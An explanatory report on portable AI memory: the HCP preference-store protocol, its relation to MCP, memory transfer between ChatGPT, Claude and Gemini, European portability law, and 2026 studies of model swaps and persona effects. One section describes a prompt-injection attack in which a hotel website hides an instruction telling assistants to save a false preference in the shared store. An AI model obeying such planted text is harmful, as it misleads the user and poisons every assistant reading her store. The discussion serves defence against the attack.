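HCP connects AI clients, such as ChatGPT, to memory managers, which store and retrieve information about a user. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, a memory manager can be as simple as a saved conversation or as complex as a vector database, which finds entries by similarity of meaning. An HCP server sits between the client and the memory manager, so neither depends on how the other is implemented. The server offers the client three tools: preference search, preference update, and schema definition, which helps the model interpret the user's preferences.

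In the March design, the store holds readable entries, each with a date, source, category and confidence level. It may also have a vector index for search. The index depends on the model that computed it, but a provider can always compute a new one from the text.

Suppose the user who likes short answers with sources is going to Lisbon and connects a travel assistant to her store. The example's entries and exchange are invented, but the functions come from the lab's description and the March design.

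| Entry | Category | Source | Open to the travel assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants short answers with sources | Communication | Stated by her | Yes |
| No gluten | Diet | Stated by her | Yes |
| Coeliac disease, diagnosed in 2019 | Health | Stated by her | No |
| Prefers trains to short flights | Travel | Stated by her | Yes |
| May like expensive hotels | Travel | Inferred by another assistant | Yes |

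She signs in to the HCP server and grants the assistant access to her communication, diet and travel preferences until the end of the month. The server gives the assistant a token, a string of characters that represents these permissions and must accompany every request. The assistant calls the schema tool to learn what kinds of preference the store holds. It fetches her communication preferences straight away because they apply to every answer.

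When a user asks where to eat tonight, the assistant searches the store for preferences about restaurants. The server checks the token, the memory manager looks for relevant entries, and the assistant receives "no gluten". It adds this text to the generator's prompt, and the generator suggests two restaurants with a link to each menu. A log records which entry the assistant read and when.

If $M$ is the set of entries, $S$ the permitted categories and $q$ the request, the server returns

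$$D=\{\,m\in M:\ \text{category}(m)\in S\ \text{ and }\ m\ \text{is relevant to}\ q\,\}$$

Ordinary code can enforce the first condition every time. The second requires judgement, usually by a model, and models tend to choose too much. *Who Is Personalization Actually For?* (Language Interaction Lab, 2026) summarises a study with 550 real conversations and about 19,000 human judgements, in which models selected two to three times as many facts about the user as were relevant. The scope at least limits the extra facts to the permitted categories.

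However, the scope works only as well as the entries are labelled. If she had written "coeliac disease, so no gluten" as one entry under diet, the server would have to remove the diagnosis before answering. Even with perfect labels, an assistant can guess the disease from "no gluten" or a religion from "halal meals only".

Over dinner she tells the assistant that she has stopped eating meat. The assistant calls the update tool, and the server records "vegetarian" as a candidate entry with its source and date. She can inspect and correct the entry. If the assistant had instead relied on two meatless orders, the server would have to mark the entry as an inference. Back home, she revokes the assistant's access, and the server rejects the assistant's next search.

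### How HCP relates to MCP

HCP resembles the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. Anthropic introduced MCP in late 2024, and OpenAI and Google now support it, according to *Learning Context* (2025), a proposal for a portable record of what a student knows. In MCP, a host such as a chat application connects through a client to one or more servers. Each server can offer tools that perform a function, resources that supply data, and prompts that serve as templates. The HCP project calls ChatGPT a client, but in MCP's terms it is a host.

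*Whose Is This?* (2026), a paper on inferring who owns an object, uses an MCP tool to give the model each person's usage counts and recent interactions, so the prompt doesn't have to contain the whole history. Preference search would similarly keep a user's whole profile out of the prompt.

HCP's three tools could run on an MCP server. MCP would determine how an assistant finds and calls the tools, and HCP would determine what they do. HCP's definitions are needed because two stores that both follow MCP could still file "no gluten" under different categories, such as diet in the first and health in the second. A language model can often handle this difference by reading the descriptions, but permissions need fixed meanings. If the user has refused access to health, an assistant can still read the entry in the first store but not in the second.

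*Protocols and Power* (Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025) recommends a similar division, with a standard "memory server profile" that uses MCP. In *Learning Context*, the student's record is an MCP server. Tutoring software queries it at the start of a session and updates it with new evidence. The software receives a structured snapshot and needs no direct access to the raw personal data.

### What exists so far

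Shah and colleagues have a working prototype, and the *Loyal Agents* website, from Stanford Digital Economy Lab and Consumer Reports, lists an open-source demonstration on GitHub in which AI agents share preference information. According to its HCP page, the lab still aims to build a reference implementation, a server that other developers could copy or test against, and plans to try it on a handful of use cases.

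The March design is further from use. Its permission service, disclosure filter and access log have been described but not built, and its examples of a pupil and a patient are fictional. Stanford HAI lists common schemas, a consistent permission model, and import and export formats among the things still missing. So a user can't yet expect her next assistant to accept an HCP store, even though developers have shown that agents can share preferences through one.

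### Incentives and adoption

Shah and colleagues consider counterarguments about market incentives, adoption and high-stakes uses. They expect HCP to increase competition by making it easier to switch between services, but that also gives large providers a reason to refuse it. Stanford HAI acknowledges that the platforms best placed to build rich profiles gain most from keeping them non-portable. The workshop's participants therefore wanted open standards first and considered federal privacy policy a prerequisite. The report also recommends trials in education, health and workforce services, where a portable record is most clearly useful.

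Moure and colleagues also call incentives the key challenge. If independent memory services don't become widely used, they suggest considering penalties for vendors that lock in users' context.

Providers have more reason to read from the store than to write to it. A newcomer with few users gains at once from reading a store, and even a market leader might read one to improve its answers. But a provider that writes back what it has learned mostly helps its rivals. HCP has a tool for updates, but no protocol can make a provider call it. If providers only read from the store, it will contain little beyond what the user entered herself. Consumer Reports' *The Future of Consumer-Authorized AI Agents* lists experts from Google, OpenAI and Microsoft among those at a workshop on such agents, but their attendance doesn't commit their companies to anything.

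Users have been slow to adopt personal data stores. Solid pods, an earlier kind of store with revocable permissions, struggled because users had to host them and few applications supported them. Stanford HAI expects language models to help adoption because people can now state or change a preference in ordinary language, and agents that work across many applications make a shared store more valuable.

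Consumers often complain when a system forgets their preferences or asks for the same information again, according to ITIF, an American technology-policy think tank. But a provider's built-in memory relieves that annoyance without any setup, whereas a do-it-yourself store can take effort. In an essay published by O'Reilly, a writer who had kept personal context in text files for a year found them legible and portable but hard to reach from a phone, and agents running anywhere but the writer's laptop could not read them. A hosted HCP store would solve these access problems, but the user would have to trust the host.

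### High-stakes uses

A shared record could help most in health, but a mistake there could also do the most harm. Stanford HAI calls for strict consent, separate compartments and access tied to a purpose. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) distinguishes preferences such as tone and length, which systems can often use safely, from information about health, religion or emotional state, which needs stronger consent and deletion controls.

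*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that factual accuracy and safety-critical information should stay the same whatever the user prefers, even with her consent. If her store contains "don't mention risks", a health assistant should still warn her about a dangerous drug interaction. HCP can't enforce this because it doesn't control how the generator uses the text it receives.

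An example in the March report shows how easily an error can enter a record. A fictional boy called Ethan moves to a new state, and his clinic imports his vaccination record. The record is marked "confirmed" and was last updated on 2 February 2026, but it dates his last flu vaccination to 12 October 2026. The report recommends automatic validators, and a simple date check would have caught this error. Without one, every clinic that read a real shared record would receive the same error, though a single correction would fix it in the store.

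### Rules that people state and break

Some preferences never reach the store because users can't put them into words, which is an argument for learning from choices, as P-RLHF does. Other preferences are stored but don't match what the user does. In a blog post about personalisation in high-stakes decisions, yashsawant22 (2026) describes a personal rule against buying more of a falling investment when the reasons for holding it are weakening. The writer's trading history shows such purchases during volatile periods. The writer will ignore advice based only on the rule, but advice based only on the trades could encourage a habit the writer wants to avoid.

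A store can keep both what a user has declared and what a model has inferred if it labels each. Stanford HAI wants a strict distinction between the two, with the inferences visible and open to correction. Shah and colleagues go further and write of replacing inferred signals with stated preferences. Stanford HAI's position is probably more practical, since it would let the store use evidence from behaviour without presenting a guess as the user's own words.

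Stated preferences also go out of date. "Exam in eight weeks" has an obvious end, but a user may stop wanting expensive hotels when she leaves a job and not think to delete the entry. A provider that watches her bookings would notice the change. The March design allows for dates, periods of validity and ways to retire old entries, but a person or a program still has to notice that an entry is wrong. Relying on the user alone would repeat a weakness of earlier stores, which asked people to keep supplying data.

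### Theft, planted preferences and copies

A single store of data about a person's diet, health and finances is a more attractive target than separate records at several companies. Keeping it on the user's device would help, but most deployed memory systems send text to outside models to summarise and filter it. Sensitive entries may therefore leave the device before any assistant requests them. Stanford HAI suggests training small local models for this work and using larger ones only with explicit permission.

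*Data Portability Revisited* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement, in which applications run inside the user's private data environment and only she can access the data. *LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries* (2026) likewise argues against depending on commercial cloud models, because they would concentrate personal data in new places. Both approaches limit which language models she can use. If she wants the newest commercial model, she has to send it at least the entries relevant to her request.

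An attacker may also want to add an entry, and could do so through prompt injection, in which a model follows an instruction contained in text it reads as data. For example, a hotel's website could hide a line telling AI assistants to save "always prefers this hotel" as a preference. Authentication doesn't stop the update, because the travel assistant has a valid token. The damage from an injection might end with the conversation if nothing is saved, but an entry planted in a shared store could reach every assistant with access to travel preferences, and it would remain after the fooled model was replaced.

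The recorded source would help the user trace the entry to the travel assistant if she looked. The March design lets her inspect candidate entries but doesn't specify whether they take effect before she approves them. Requiring approval for everything would be safer, but people who get many requests tend to stop reading them. A compromise would let assistants add low-risk preferences freely but require her approval for anything about health or money. Stanford HAI lists prompt injection and data poisoning among the things benchmarks should test, but gives no results.

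Revoking access stops the next search but can't recall what the assistant has already read. "No gluten" may remain in the provider's chat logs, and the provider's own memory feature may have saved it as a separate fact. Stanford HAI wants trust to depend on enforceable operations, not on other companies' voluntary compliance, but once a company has a copy, the user has to rely on its compliance unless the law gives her a way to compel it. Sending only the necessary entries limits how much the company can keep, and the access log shows her what to ask it to delete. The March report leaves open how a withdrawal of consent should spread through connected services.

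### Fetching a preference and following it

After a model swap, HCP can offer the new generator the same entries under the same permissions. Whether the user notices a difference depends on more than access:

$$P(\text{preference met}) = P(\text{search})\times P(\text{found}\mid\text{search})\times P(\text{followed}\mid\text{found})$$

In a hypothetical example, the old model searches the store in 95% of the cases where it should, finds the right entry in 90% of those searches, and follows it 90% of the time. It therefore meets the preference in 77% of cases. The new model follows entries more reliably, at 95%, but searches in only 70% of cases, so it meets the preference in only 60%. To the user, the assistant would seem to forget her preferences more often, although nothing in her store had changed.

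Fetching general preferences at the start of each session, as the travel assistant did, solves the first problem for entries such as "wants short answers with sources". Retrieving the other entries still depends on whether the model searches and which search terms it uses. Changing the memory manager could also change the results, since HCP doesn't specify a search method.

Some entries may also lose their meaning in a new system. In the March report, a fictional pupil named Alice moves between maths platforms with a profile that includes the preference "worked examples first" and scores of 0.92 for linear equations and 0.48 for word problems. The preference makes sense on any platform, but the scores depend on the first platform's exercises, much as PReF's weights depend on its reward functions. A platform with harder exercises might have given her 0.70 for linear equations.

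Neither the March report nor the project's web pages include measurements of how well a new model follows preferences from an HCP store. The Loyal Agents website lists, as work in progress, research into whether agents understand, maintain and act on preferences accurately. Stanford HAI's proposed benchmarks would measure usefulness, excessive disclosure, the stability of the store, ease of correction and resistance to attack, but they don't include switching to a different model.

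Evidence from outside the project gives reason for caution even without a swap. In the study from the Language Interaction Lab, people judged personalised responses no better than generic ones, although LLM judges rated the personalised ones highly. Models can also apply a preference where it doesn't belong, which *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* calls irrelevant personalisation. For example, a new model could retrieve her gluten entry correctly but give her a worse answer by mentioning gluten when she asked about museum opening hours.

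A test for HCP would be fairly easy to set up. A provider could save a sample of requests along with the entries that the store returned, then give the same text to the old and new generators. It would also run each generator without the entries as a baseline. In a second run, both generators would search the store themselves, which would show how much of any loss came from searching.

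## Moving stored memories between commercial assistants

A user can already take her preferences to another company's assistant without a shared store such as HCP. Anthropic and Google both offer an import tool that supplies a prompt for her to paste into her old assistant. The old assistant writes out what it has stored about her, and she pastes that answer into the new one.

The old provider doesn't have to agree to the transfer, because its assistant is only answering a user's question. This partly gets around large providers' reluctance to share profiles, though a provider could train its assistant to refuse such prompts. The profile also passes through two language models, and either can change it.

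Google launched its tool on 26 March 2026, announcing it in *Make the switch* (Sanglaji, 2026), but at first excluded the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. PPC Land dates the British launch to 29 April, and The Decoder's *Google rolls out Gemini memory in Europe* describes a wider European release over the following weeks. Google's *ICYMI* still gave the same steps in November.

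### What each assistant lets in and out

OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT draws on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail. Saved memories are separate items and custom instructions are text the user wrote, so she can copy both from the settings.

ChatGPT's other memories are harder to copy. Since April 2025, it has also built memories in the background from past conversations, as OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes. A more capable version, which began to roll out in June 2026, continually updates a broad summary instead of adding to a list. Users can read and correct a summary of these memories, but OpenAI warns that it may omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary, or drawn from sources that ChatGPT doesn't display individually, so users may not see everything that shapes their answers.

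Claude is more open in this respect. According to Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude*, users can view the memory in settings exactly as Claude receives it, or ask for it word for word in a chat. In November 2026, Gemini gained a memory summary that users can view, edit and delete. Keverenge (2026) reports in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* that the feature is officially for American adults with a Google AI plan, although it also worked in a browser on a free account outside the United States.

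| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory out | Saved items or a partial summary, by copying | Full text, by copying | Summary, for some users |
| Chats out | ZIP file | Download for a chosen date range | Google Takeout, Google's general download service |
| Memory in | No import tool in OpenAI's memory guide; the user can paste text and ask ChatGPT to remember it | Import tool | Import tool |
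| Chats in | Uploaded file, for reference in one chat | Third-party tool | ZIP files of up to 5 GB |

OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data* describes the official download as a ZIP file containing conversations in JSON (a structured text format) and a viewer for searching them. OpenAI says the file also includes "other relevant account data" but doesn't mention memories. The download can take up to seven days to arrive, and its link expires after 24 hours. Customers on the Business, Enterprise and Healthcare plans can't request the file themselves.

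Memories and custom instructions don't transfer even between two ChatGPT accounts, according to OpenAI's *Transfer exported conversations between ChatGPT accounts*. The user can upload her old conversations to a chat in the new account, where ChatGPT can consult them. But if she wants to keep her preferences, she is in much the same position as someone who switches to a competitor.

### One move from ChatGPT to Claude

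Suppose the user who likes short answers with sources moves from ChatGPT to Claude. She starts the import in Claude's settings and copies a prompt requesting every stored memory and anything else ChatGPT has learned from past conversations. The request covers her instructions about tone and format, personal details, projects, tools, and corrections to the assistant's behaviour. The prompt also includes instructions to keep her wording where possible, date each entry, and avoid summarising, grouping or omitting anything.

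ChatGPT's response includes the list and, as the prompt requests, a statement of whether it is complete. This statement is weak evidence, because ChatGPT doesn't search the whole history for every response and can't include memories it hasn't retrieved. Asking again about one subject at a time, such as travel or food, may retrieve more memories.

She deletes any lines she doesn't want to share and pastes the rest into Claude. Claude extracts what it takes to be the key information and saves it as separate entries, which she can review. Anthropic warns that Claude's memory focuses on work and may not keep unrelated personal details. The company also calls imports experimental and acknowledges that Claude may fail to take up imported memories. Yet on its promotional page, *Switch to Claude without starting over*, Anthropic promises a first conversation that feels like the hundredth.

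The following invented entries show what is likely to happen to different parts of her profile.

| What ChatGPT has | Likely result in Claude |
|---|---|
| Saved memory: "Wants short answers with sources" | Arrives, perhaps in different words |
| Custom instruction: "Use British spelling" | Arrives if ChatGPT lists it; she can also copy it from the settings |
| Saved memory: "No gluten" | Claude may leave it out because it has nothing to do with work |
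| Inference from past chats: prefers trains to short flights | Arrives only if ChatGPT retrieves it |
| Long drafts that she rejected | Stay in the old chat history |
| Emails that ChatGPT could read through Gmail | Stay behind unless she gives Claude access too |

Claude doesn't filter entries by how much they matter to the user. Losing "no gluten" could make her ill, while losing her preference for short answers would only annoy her. She can restore a missing entry by telling Claude what to add, but only if she notices it is missing. To check, she could save the exported list as a file and compare it with Claude's entries, which would take a few minutes.

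The exported copy also stops updating once the user makes it. OpenAI designed its newer memory system to change a planned trip to Singapore into a past one after the date passes. An exported list still describes the trip as upcoming until the new assistant or the user corrects it, so it helps to keep the dates.

### Two prompts that ask for different things

Gemini's import prompt differs from Claude's in ways that affect which preferences are transferred. 9to5Google's *Gemini now lets you import chats and memory from other AI apps* reproduces the prompt in full. The prompt has the old assistant summarise what it knows about the user in five categories: demographics, interests and preferences, relationships, dated events and plans, and instructions. The instructions category may include only rules from stored memories, not from conversations.

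A user might spend six months trimming long answers and asking for sources without ever telling the assistant to remember a rule. Her preference would be plain from the conversations, but this restriction would keep it out of the instructions category. It might appear under interests and preferences, but that category is for "sustained, active engagements", which describes hobbies better than a taste in answers. Claude's prompt covers corrections to the assistant's behaviour without this restriction, so it is more likely to capture the preference.

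Gemini's rule does have a benefit, because a looser prompt could turn a single request for a rhyming reply into a permanent instruction. Gemini's prompt also asks for a quotation and a date as evidence for each entry. Language models sometimes invent such details, but a user leaving ChatGPT can check a quotation by searching for it in the viewer that comes with her download.

Both tools accept pasted text, so she could export her memories with Claude's prompt and paste the result into Gemini. Gemini also has a separate field for standing instructions, which Punto Informatico's *Gemini ricorda e importa le conversazioni anche in Italia* describes. Instead of importing the few preferences that matter most, such as "short answers with sources", she could enter them there without a model rewriting them first.

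Neither Anthropic nor Google states in its import instructions how many memories an import preserves. They could measure this by saving a known set of preferences in an old account, running the transfer many times, and counting the entries that arrive unchanged, altered or not at all. An entry that arrives unchanged may still affect the new model differently from the old one.

### Moving the conversations themselves

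Gemini can also import whole chat histories from ChatGPT and Claude. Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* lists a limit of five ZIP files a day, each up to 5 GB, and processing can take a day. Users must be at least 18 and have a personal account. The imported chats appear alongside their Gemini chats, and users can search and continue them.

In POPI's terms, pasting a memory transfers the profile $z$, while importing a chat history transfers the signals $s$ from which the profile is derived. Sanglaji gives the example of a past conversation comparing hotels in Barcelona, which could help Gemini plan a trip around the neighbourhood the user chose. A short list of facts would probably omit the neighbourhood. Chat histories can also preserve the user's objections to earlier answers, the kind of evidence that helped AlignXplore+.

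Claude's own tool imports only memories, but third-party software can move single conversations. In Tom's Guide's *I moved my ChatGPT context to Claude*, a reporter tested SkillSync, which converts chats between assistants' formats. The test conversation had about 20 messages, including a project brief, instructions about tone and several formatting rules. When asked only for the next section, Claude followed the earlier instructions. Headings, lists and code blocks transferred, but uploaded PDFs and images did not. The test doesn't show that Claude could infer an unstated preference from a long history, because it is one reporter's impression of one conversation and the instructions were in the transferred text.

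Importing everything reduces the user's privacy. Google saves imported chats in the user's activity record and uses this data to improve its services, including by training AI models. The old provider also keeps its copy until the user deletes it. To delete information held by OpenAI, the user has to delete both the saved memory and the chat in which they first shared the information, then remove it from any files or connected apps. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days.

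A user can limit this exposure by sending less. Puda, a research system from 2026, lets the user choose how much detail to share. With commercial assistants, she can make a similar choice by hand, for example by giving her main assistant the full history and a rarely used one only the line about short, sourced answers.

### What European law lets a user demand

Article 20 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right to receive the personal data they have provided to a company. The company must supply the data in a structured, commonly used and machine-readable format and must not hinder people from passing it to another company. People can also have the data sent directly to the other company where this is technically feasible. The right applies only to data processed automatically on the basis of the person's consent or a contract with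 them.

The scope of the right depends on what counts as "provided". The Article 29 Working Party, a body of European privacy regulators, interpreted the word in 2017 guidelines that its successor, the European Data Protection Board, later endorsed. Under these guidelines, a person provides both what they knowingly enter and what a service observes them doing, such as their searches. The right does not cover data that the company creates by analysing this material, and the regulators expressly excluded the results of profiling and personalisation.

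For the user in the example, the right would cover her messages and custom instructions, and probably a record of which drafts she chose. It would not cover an assistant's guess that she may like expensive hotels. A memory that a model condensed from her statements is harder to classify, since she supplied the facts but the model selected and worded them. The guidelines are older than assistants with memory, so a court or regulator could decide these cases differently.

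Article 15 of the GDPR gives a user access to the personal data a company holds about her, including its inferences. The 2017 guidelines on data portability point to this right for data that portability doesn't cover. If she makes the request electronically, the company must normally answer in a commonly used electronic form, but that needn't be a structured file that another assistant can load.

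The law gives the user a stronger claim to the signals $s$ than to the profile $z$. A competitor with a good inference system may need only the signals. However, the GDPR doesn't require companies to make their systems compatible. Article 20 places its duty on the company that holds the data, so it doesn't oblige Google to accept ChatGPT's files. Google accepts them because it wants the customers.

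The Digital Markets Act (DMA), which regulates the largest online platforms, goes further. Article 6(9) requires free, continuous and real-time access to data that users provide or generate by using a platform. The provider of an assistant under this duty might have to send a competitor continuous updates, rather than a file a week later. But the duty covers only services that the European Commission has designated. The act can cover virtual assistants, but Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026) lists eight designated Google services, and Gemini is not among them.

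The Commission designated ChatGPT on 31 August 2026 under a different law, the Digital Services Act. Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* lists the main duties that follow, including risk assessments, independent audits and access for researchers, but not portability. OpenAI had reported about 159 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function, far above the DMA's threshold of 45 million. The DMA also sets thresholds for business users and for turnover or market value, and its duties would begin only after a separate designation.

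Two DMA decisions of July 2026 concern AI assistants, but neither covers transferring stored memories between them. One requires Google to share anonymised search data, which by design can't serve as an individual's profile. The other opens Android features to competing assistants, including voice activation and the ability to act in other apps. Google has appealed against both, according to Macfarlanes.

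The Android decision could still help a new assistant learn about its user. *Europe Can Open Phones to Rival AI Without Closing the Door* (Bologa, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that may need to read an email, check a calendar and send a reply to rearrange a meeting. With the user's permission, an assistant with that access could work out from her bookings that she prefers trains, even if her old provider never released that inference. It would learn much less from her emails and calendar about how long she likes answers to be.

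## Two 2026 experiments on what changes when the model changes

When a user imports a chat history into a new assistant, it includes the old assistant's answers as well as the user's own words. A short written profile leaves those answers out, but the new model may still respond to the profile differently from the old one. Two experiments from September and October 2026 measure these two effects separately.

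### Continuing from another model's record

In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the language model inside an agent, a system that works through a task by searching, clicking and reading the results. Each test was a series of sessions that depended on one another. In the shopping series, the agent bought six compatible products, one per session, from a shared budget. In the travel series, it added one traveller per session to a group trip, with requests such as joining another traveller for dinner. In the web search series, it answered questions that added one constraint after another. The agent kept a record of its reasoning, actions, results and answers, which it read at the start of each new session.

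A source model handled the first quarter, half or three quarters of each series. A recipient model then took over the source's record, along with whatever the source had already bought or planned. For the baseline, the recipient handled the whole series itself. If $PS$ is the share of the remaining sessions that the agent completes correctly, the effect of taking over from source $X$ on recipient $Y$ is

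$$PS_{X\to Y}-PS_Y$$

Both scores come from the same recipient on the same sessions, so the recipient's general ability cancels out.

The effect was large in shopping. Qwen3.5-27B completed 62.1% of the remaining sessions when it continued from its own record, but only 28.7% when it took over from the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B. The small model's completion rate rose from 12.9% to 47.5% when it took over from the large one.

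Some of this is expected, because a wrong purchase makes it harder to find a compatible product later. Choi and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only pairs of runs in which both models had got the same earlier sessions right and wrong. The table shows the effect in percentage points, first for all runs and then for these matched runs.

| Source → recipient | Shopping: all | Matched | Travel: all | Matched | Web search: all | Matched |
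|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B → Qwen3.5-27B | −33.4 | −14.5 | −23.3 | −12.0 | −2.1 | −1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-4B → DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | −14.8 | −5.8 | −13.4 | −0.6 | −5.5 | −3.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B → Qwen3.5-4B | +34.6 | +23.5 | +11.7 | +7.6 | +2.9 | +2.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash → Qwen3.5-4B | +29.3 | +20.3 | +8.9 | +8.0 | +9.8 | +7.1 |
| Gemma-4-31B → Qwen3.5-27B | −2.1 | −2.2 | −22.1 | −14.6 | −2.0 | −3.4 |
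| Qwen3.5-27B → Gemma-4-31B | −0.5 | +1.7 | +14.4 | +12.5 | +2.0 | +1.9 |

Most of the effects shrink in the matched runs, but taking over from a stronger model still generally helps, and taking over from a weaker one generally hurts. The matching is imperfect because two models that failed the same shopping session may have bought different wrong products and left different amounts of money. The matched shopping runs for the two Qwen models also come from only 45 of the 150 series.

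The effects were mostly smaller in web search, where the two Qwen models started only 6.5 points apart, so the recipient had less to gain or lose.

### Habits in the record

To see what the recipients did differently, Choi and colleagues measured features of their behaviour, such as the number of words in a search query. Another language model helped to propose the features, and fixed rules then counted them. If $v_X$ and $v_Y$ are the averages for the source and recipient with their own records, and $v_{X\to Y}$ is the recipient's average after the swap, the shift is

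$$\pi=\frac{v_{X\to Y}-v_Y}{v_X-v_Y}$$

A shift of 0 means the recipient behaved as it did with its own record, and 1 means it matched the source. Qwen3.5-27B used 8.2 words per query with its own record, and Qwen3.5-4B used 3.8. The 27B model's shift was 0.85, so it used about 4.5 words with the 4B model's record. The last two columns below are calculated from the published shifts in the same way.

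| Feature | 4B, own record | 27B, own record | 27B, with 4B's record | 4B, with 27B's record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping: words per query | 3.8 | 8.2 | 4.5 | 7.9 |
| Shopping: queries that copy most of a listed option | 7% | 39% | 10% | 35% |
| Shopping: reasoning steps that mention checking | 25% | 32% | 25% | 30% |
| Shopping: sessions that end without a purchase | 17% | 1% | 14% | 15% |
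| Travel: meals filled in | 65% | 74% | 65% | 74% |
| Web search: answers with a bold "Exact Answer" label | 36% | 63% | 39% | 67% |

The recipients also copied habits that were not useful. Qwen3.5-27B repeated an identical query in 48% of its shopping sessions, compared with 8% for the small model, whose rate then rose about three quarters of the way to 48%.

Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.5-27B are about equally good at shopping, and their scores hardly changed when one took over from the other. But the length of the new model's queries moved almost 90% of the way towards that of the model it replaced. A provider that checked only success rates would miss such a change, though a user might notice it.

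Habits carried over less in web search. The retrieved documents made the record so long that the agent often had to replace the earlier parts of the record with a summary. Before the first summary, the shifts resembled those in shopping and travel, which is why the bold label is so clear in the table. Afterwards, most features moved back towards the recipient's usual behaviour.

Choi and colleagues caution that these shifts alone don't establish that the habits caused the changes in scores. For example, sessions may have ended without a purchase because the large model copied the small model's tendency to give up, or because the small model spent too much of the budget. The experiment also used a single run per condition, so it doesn't show how much the results would vary between runs.

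### What to pass on

Choi and colleagues also tried removing the source model's reasoning from the record at the swap, and replacing each earlier session with a summary. Both changes reduced the carry-over of habits, but their effect on performance depended on which model took over.

| Average score over the three tasks (%) | Own record | Source's full record | Reasoning removed | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
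| Qwen3.5-27B after Qwen3.5-4B | 43.3 | 23.7 | 25.3 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3.5-4B after Qwen3.5-27B | 12.2 | 28.6 | 12.5 | 14.7 |

Summarising earlier sessions avoided some of the harm to the large model but lost most of the benefit to the small one. For repeated swaps, Choi and colleagues therefore propose summarising only the weaker model's sessions when a stronger model takes over, and passing on the full record when a weaker model takes over. This worked better than passing on the full record every time in all 16 settings they tested, and better than summarising every earlier session in 11 of them.

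A smaller test with 20 series of physics problems was an exception. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 52.7% with the small model's record and 44.9% with its own. It also hit the length limit in fewer sessions with the small model's record (6.3% instead of 15.2%), which may explain the higher score.

The condition without reasoning is the most informative one for imported chats. The major commercial models don't expose their raw reasoning through their standard interfaces, so an export of visible messages would resemble a record with the reasoning removed. Such a record can still pass on a style of answering. DeepSeek used the bold label in 4% of sessions with its own web search record, about 30% with the small model's record, about 31% with that record minus its reasoning, and about 2% with summaries.

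This matters to the user who spent six months trimming long answers. Her chat history contains both her objections and every long answer she objected to. A new model that reads the history directly might treat those answers as examples to follow. Leaving them out would lose useful evidence, since AlignXplore+ inferred preferences better when its input included what people had rejected.

One solution is to split the work as POPI does, so that the rejected answers go only to the step that writes the profile and not to the generator. This is an inference from Choi and colleagues' tests of shopping, travel and search agents, which did not include conversations with a user who had stated preferences about style.

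### The same description in different models

A written profile does not use the old model's examples, but its effect depends on how the new model responds to the text. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, measured how much such responses differ between models. They gave open models with seven to nine billion parameters a short description of a person, then asked each model to choose between two answers as that person would.

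To measure the effect of one attribute, they changed only that attribute and recorded how far the model's preference moved. Suppose a model chooses answer A with a probability of 40% when the person avoids risk and 70% when the person seeks it. The effect is the difference in log odds:

$$\log\frac{0.7}{0.3}-\log\frac{0.4}{0.6}=1.25$$

Zhou and colleagues did this for 57 attributes, including age, religion, risk tolerance and sleep quality. They then used one model's effects to predict another's. Some models react more strongly to every description, so they first multiplied all the source's effects by a single number, fitted on 181 questions. They tested the predictions on 45 new questions with

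$$Q^2=1-\frac{\sum(\text{actual effect}-\text{predicted effect})^2}{\sum(\text{actual effect})^2}$$

with weights that balance the attributes and types of question. A perfect prediction scores 1, and predicting that descriptions never change the answer scores 0. Suppose two descriptions each move the source by 1, while in the target the first has an effect of 2 and the second has none. The best single multiplier is 1, both predictions are wrong by 1, and $Q^2$ is $1-2/4=0.5$.

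The actual results were close to this example. Across 42 combinations of source and target, the median was 0.47 and the range was 0.38 to 0.70. The target's own base model, the version before it was trained to follow instructions, predicted the target's effects better, at 0.62 to 0.79. It was significantly better than the source model in 40 of the 42 combinations. The best result for a source model was from Tülu-3 to Llama-3.1, which share a base model.

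Other parts of the experiment apply the same measure to smaller changes. The question sets differ somewhat between rows, so small differences in the results mean little.

| What changed | $Q^2$ after one rescaling |
|---|---|
| The last stage of training, same model | 0.98–0.99 |
| The DPO stage of training, same model | 0.94–0.97 |
| The wording of the prompt, same model | 0.70–0.82 |
| Training after the base model (all stages in four models, only the first stage in three) | 0.62–0.79 |
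| A different model | 0.38–0.70 |

A profile should therefore keep its effect better through a minor update than through a switch to an unrelated model. The figure for wording matters when an assistant rewords imported memories. In Qwen3, rewording seems to have mainly changed the strength of the reaction, because the old effects scored only 0.28 unchanged but 0.81 when rescaled.

When a user moves a text profile to a new model, nothing adjusts the profile for how strongly that model responds to it. On the 45 new questions, the same descriptions had about four times the effect in Qwen2.5 as in OLMo-3, with typical effects of 6.7 and 1.7 log odds. Models may also differ in this way in how strongly they respond to style preferences.

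### When the direction differs

Evidence that the same text can push models in opposite directions is more limited. Zhou and colleagues combined a person's country, the United States or India, with a preference that was either relevant or irrelevant to the question. They divided the country's effect when the preference was relevant by its effect when the preference was irrelevant. Training reduced this ratio in Tülu-3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 but raised it in Qwen3.5. Training therefore shifted how the models weighed the two pieces of information in opposite directions, but this doesn't mean that the country pushed them towards opposite answers.

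A comparison with American survey data provides more direct evidence. The models reproduced the direction of differences between real groups' answers in only 57 to 70% of cases, whereas two halves of the human respondents agreed 95% of the time. If one model is right in 70% of cases and another in 57% of the same cases, they must disagree about the direction in at least 13%.

In six of eight survey comparisons between versions of a model, the version that reacted more to the descriptions matched real answers less well. Most of this extra error came from overconfidence, and adjusting each model's confidence with one number nearly removed it. The adjustment could not correct predictions that were in the wrong direction.

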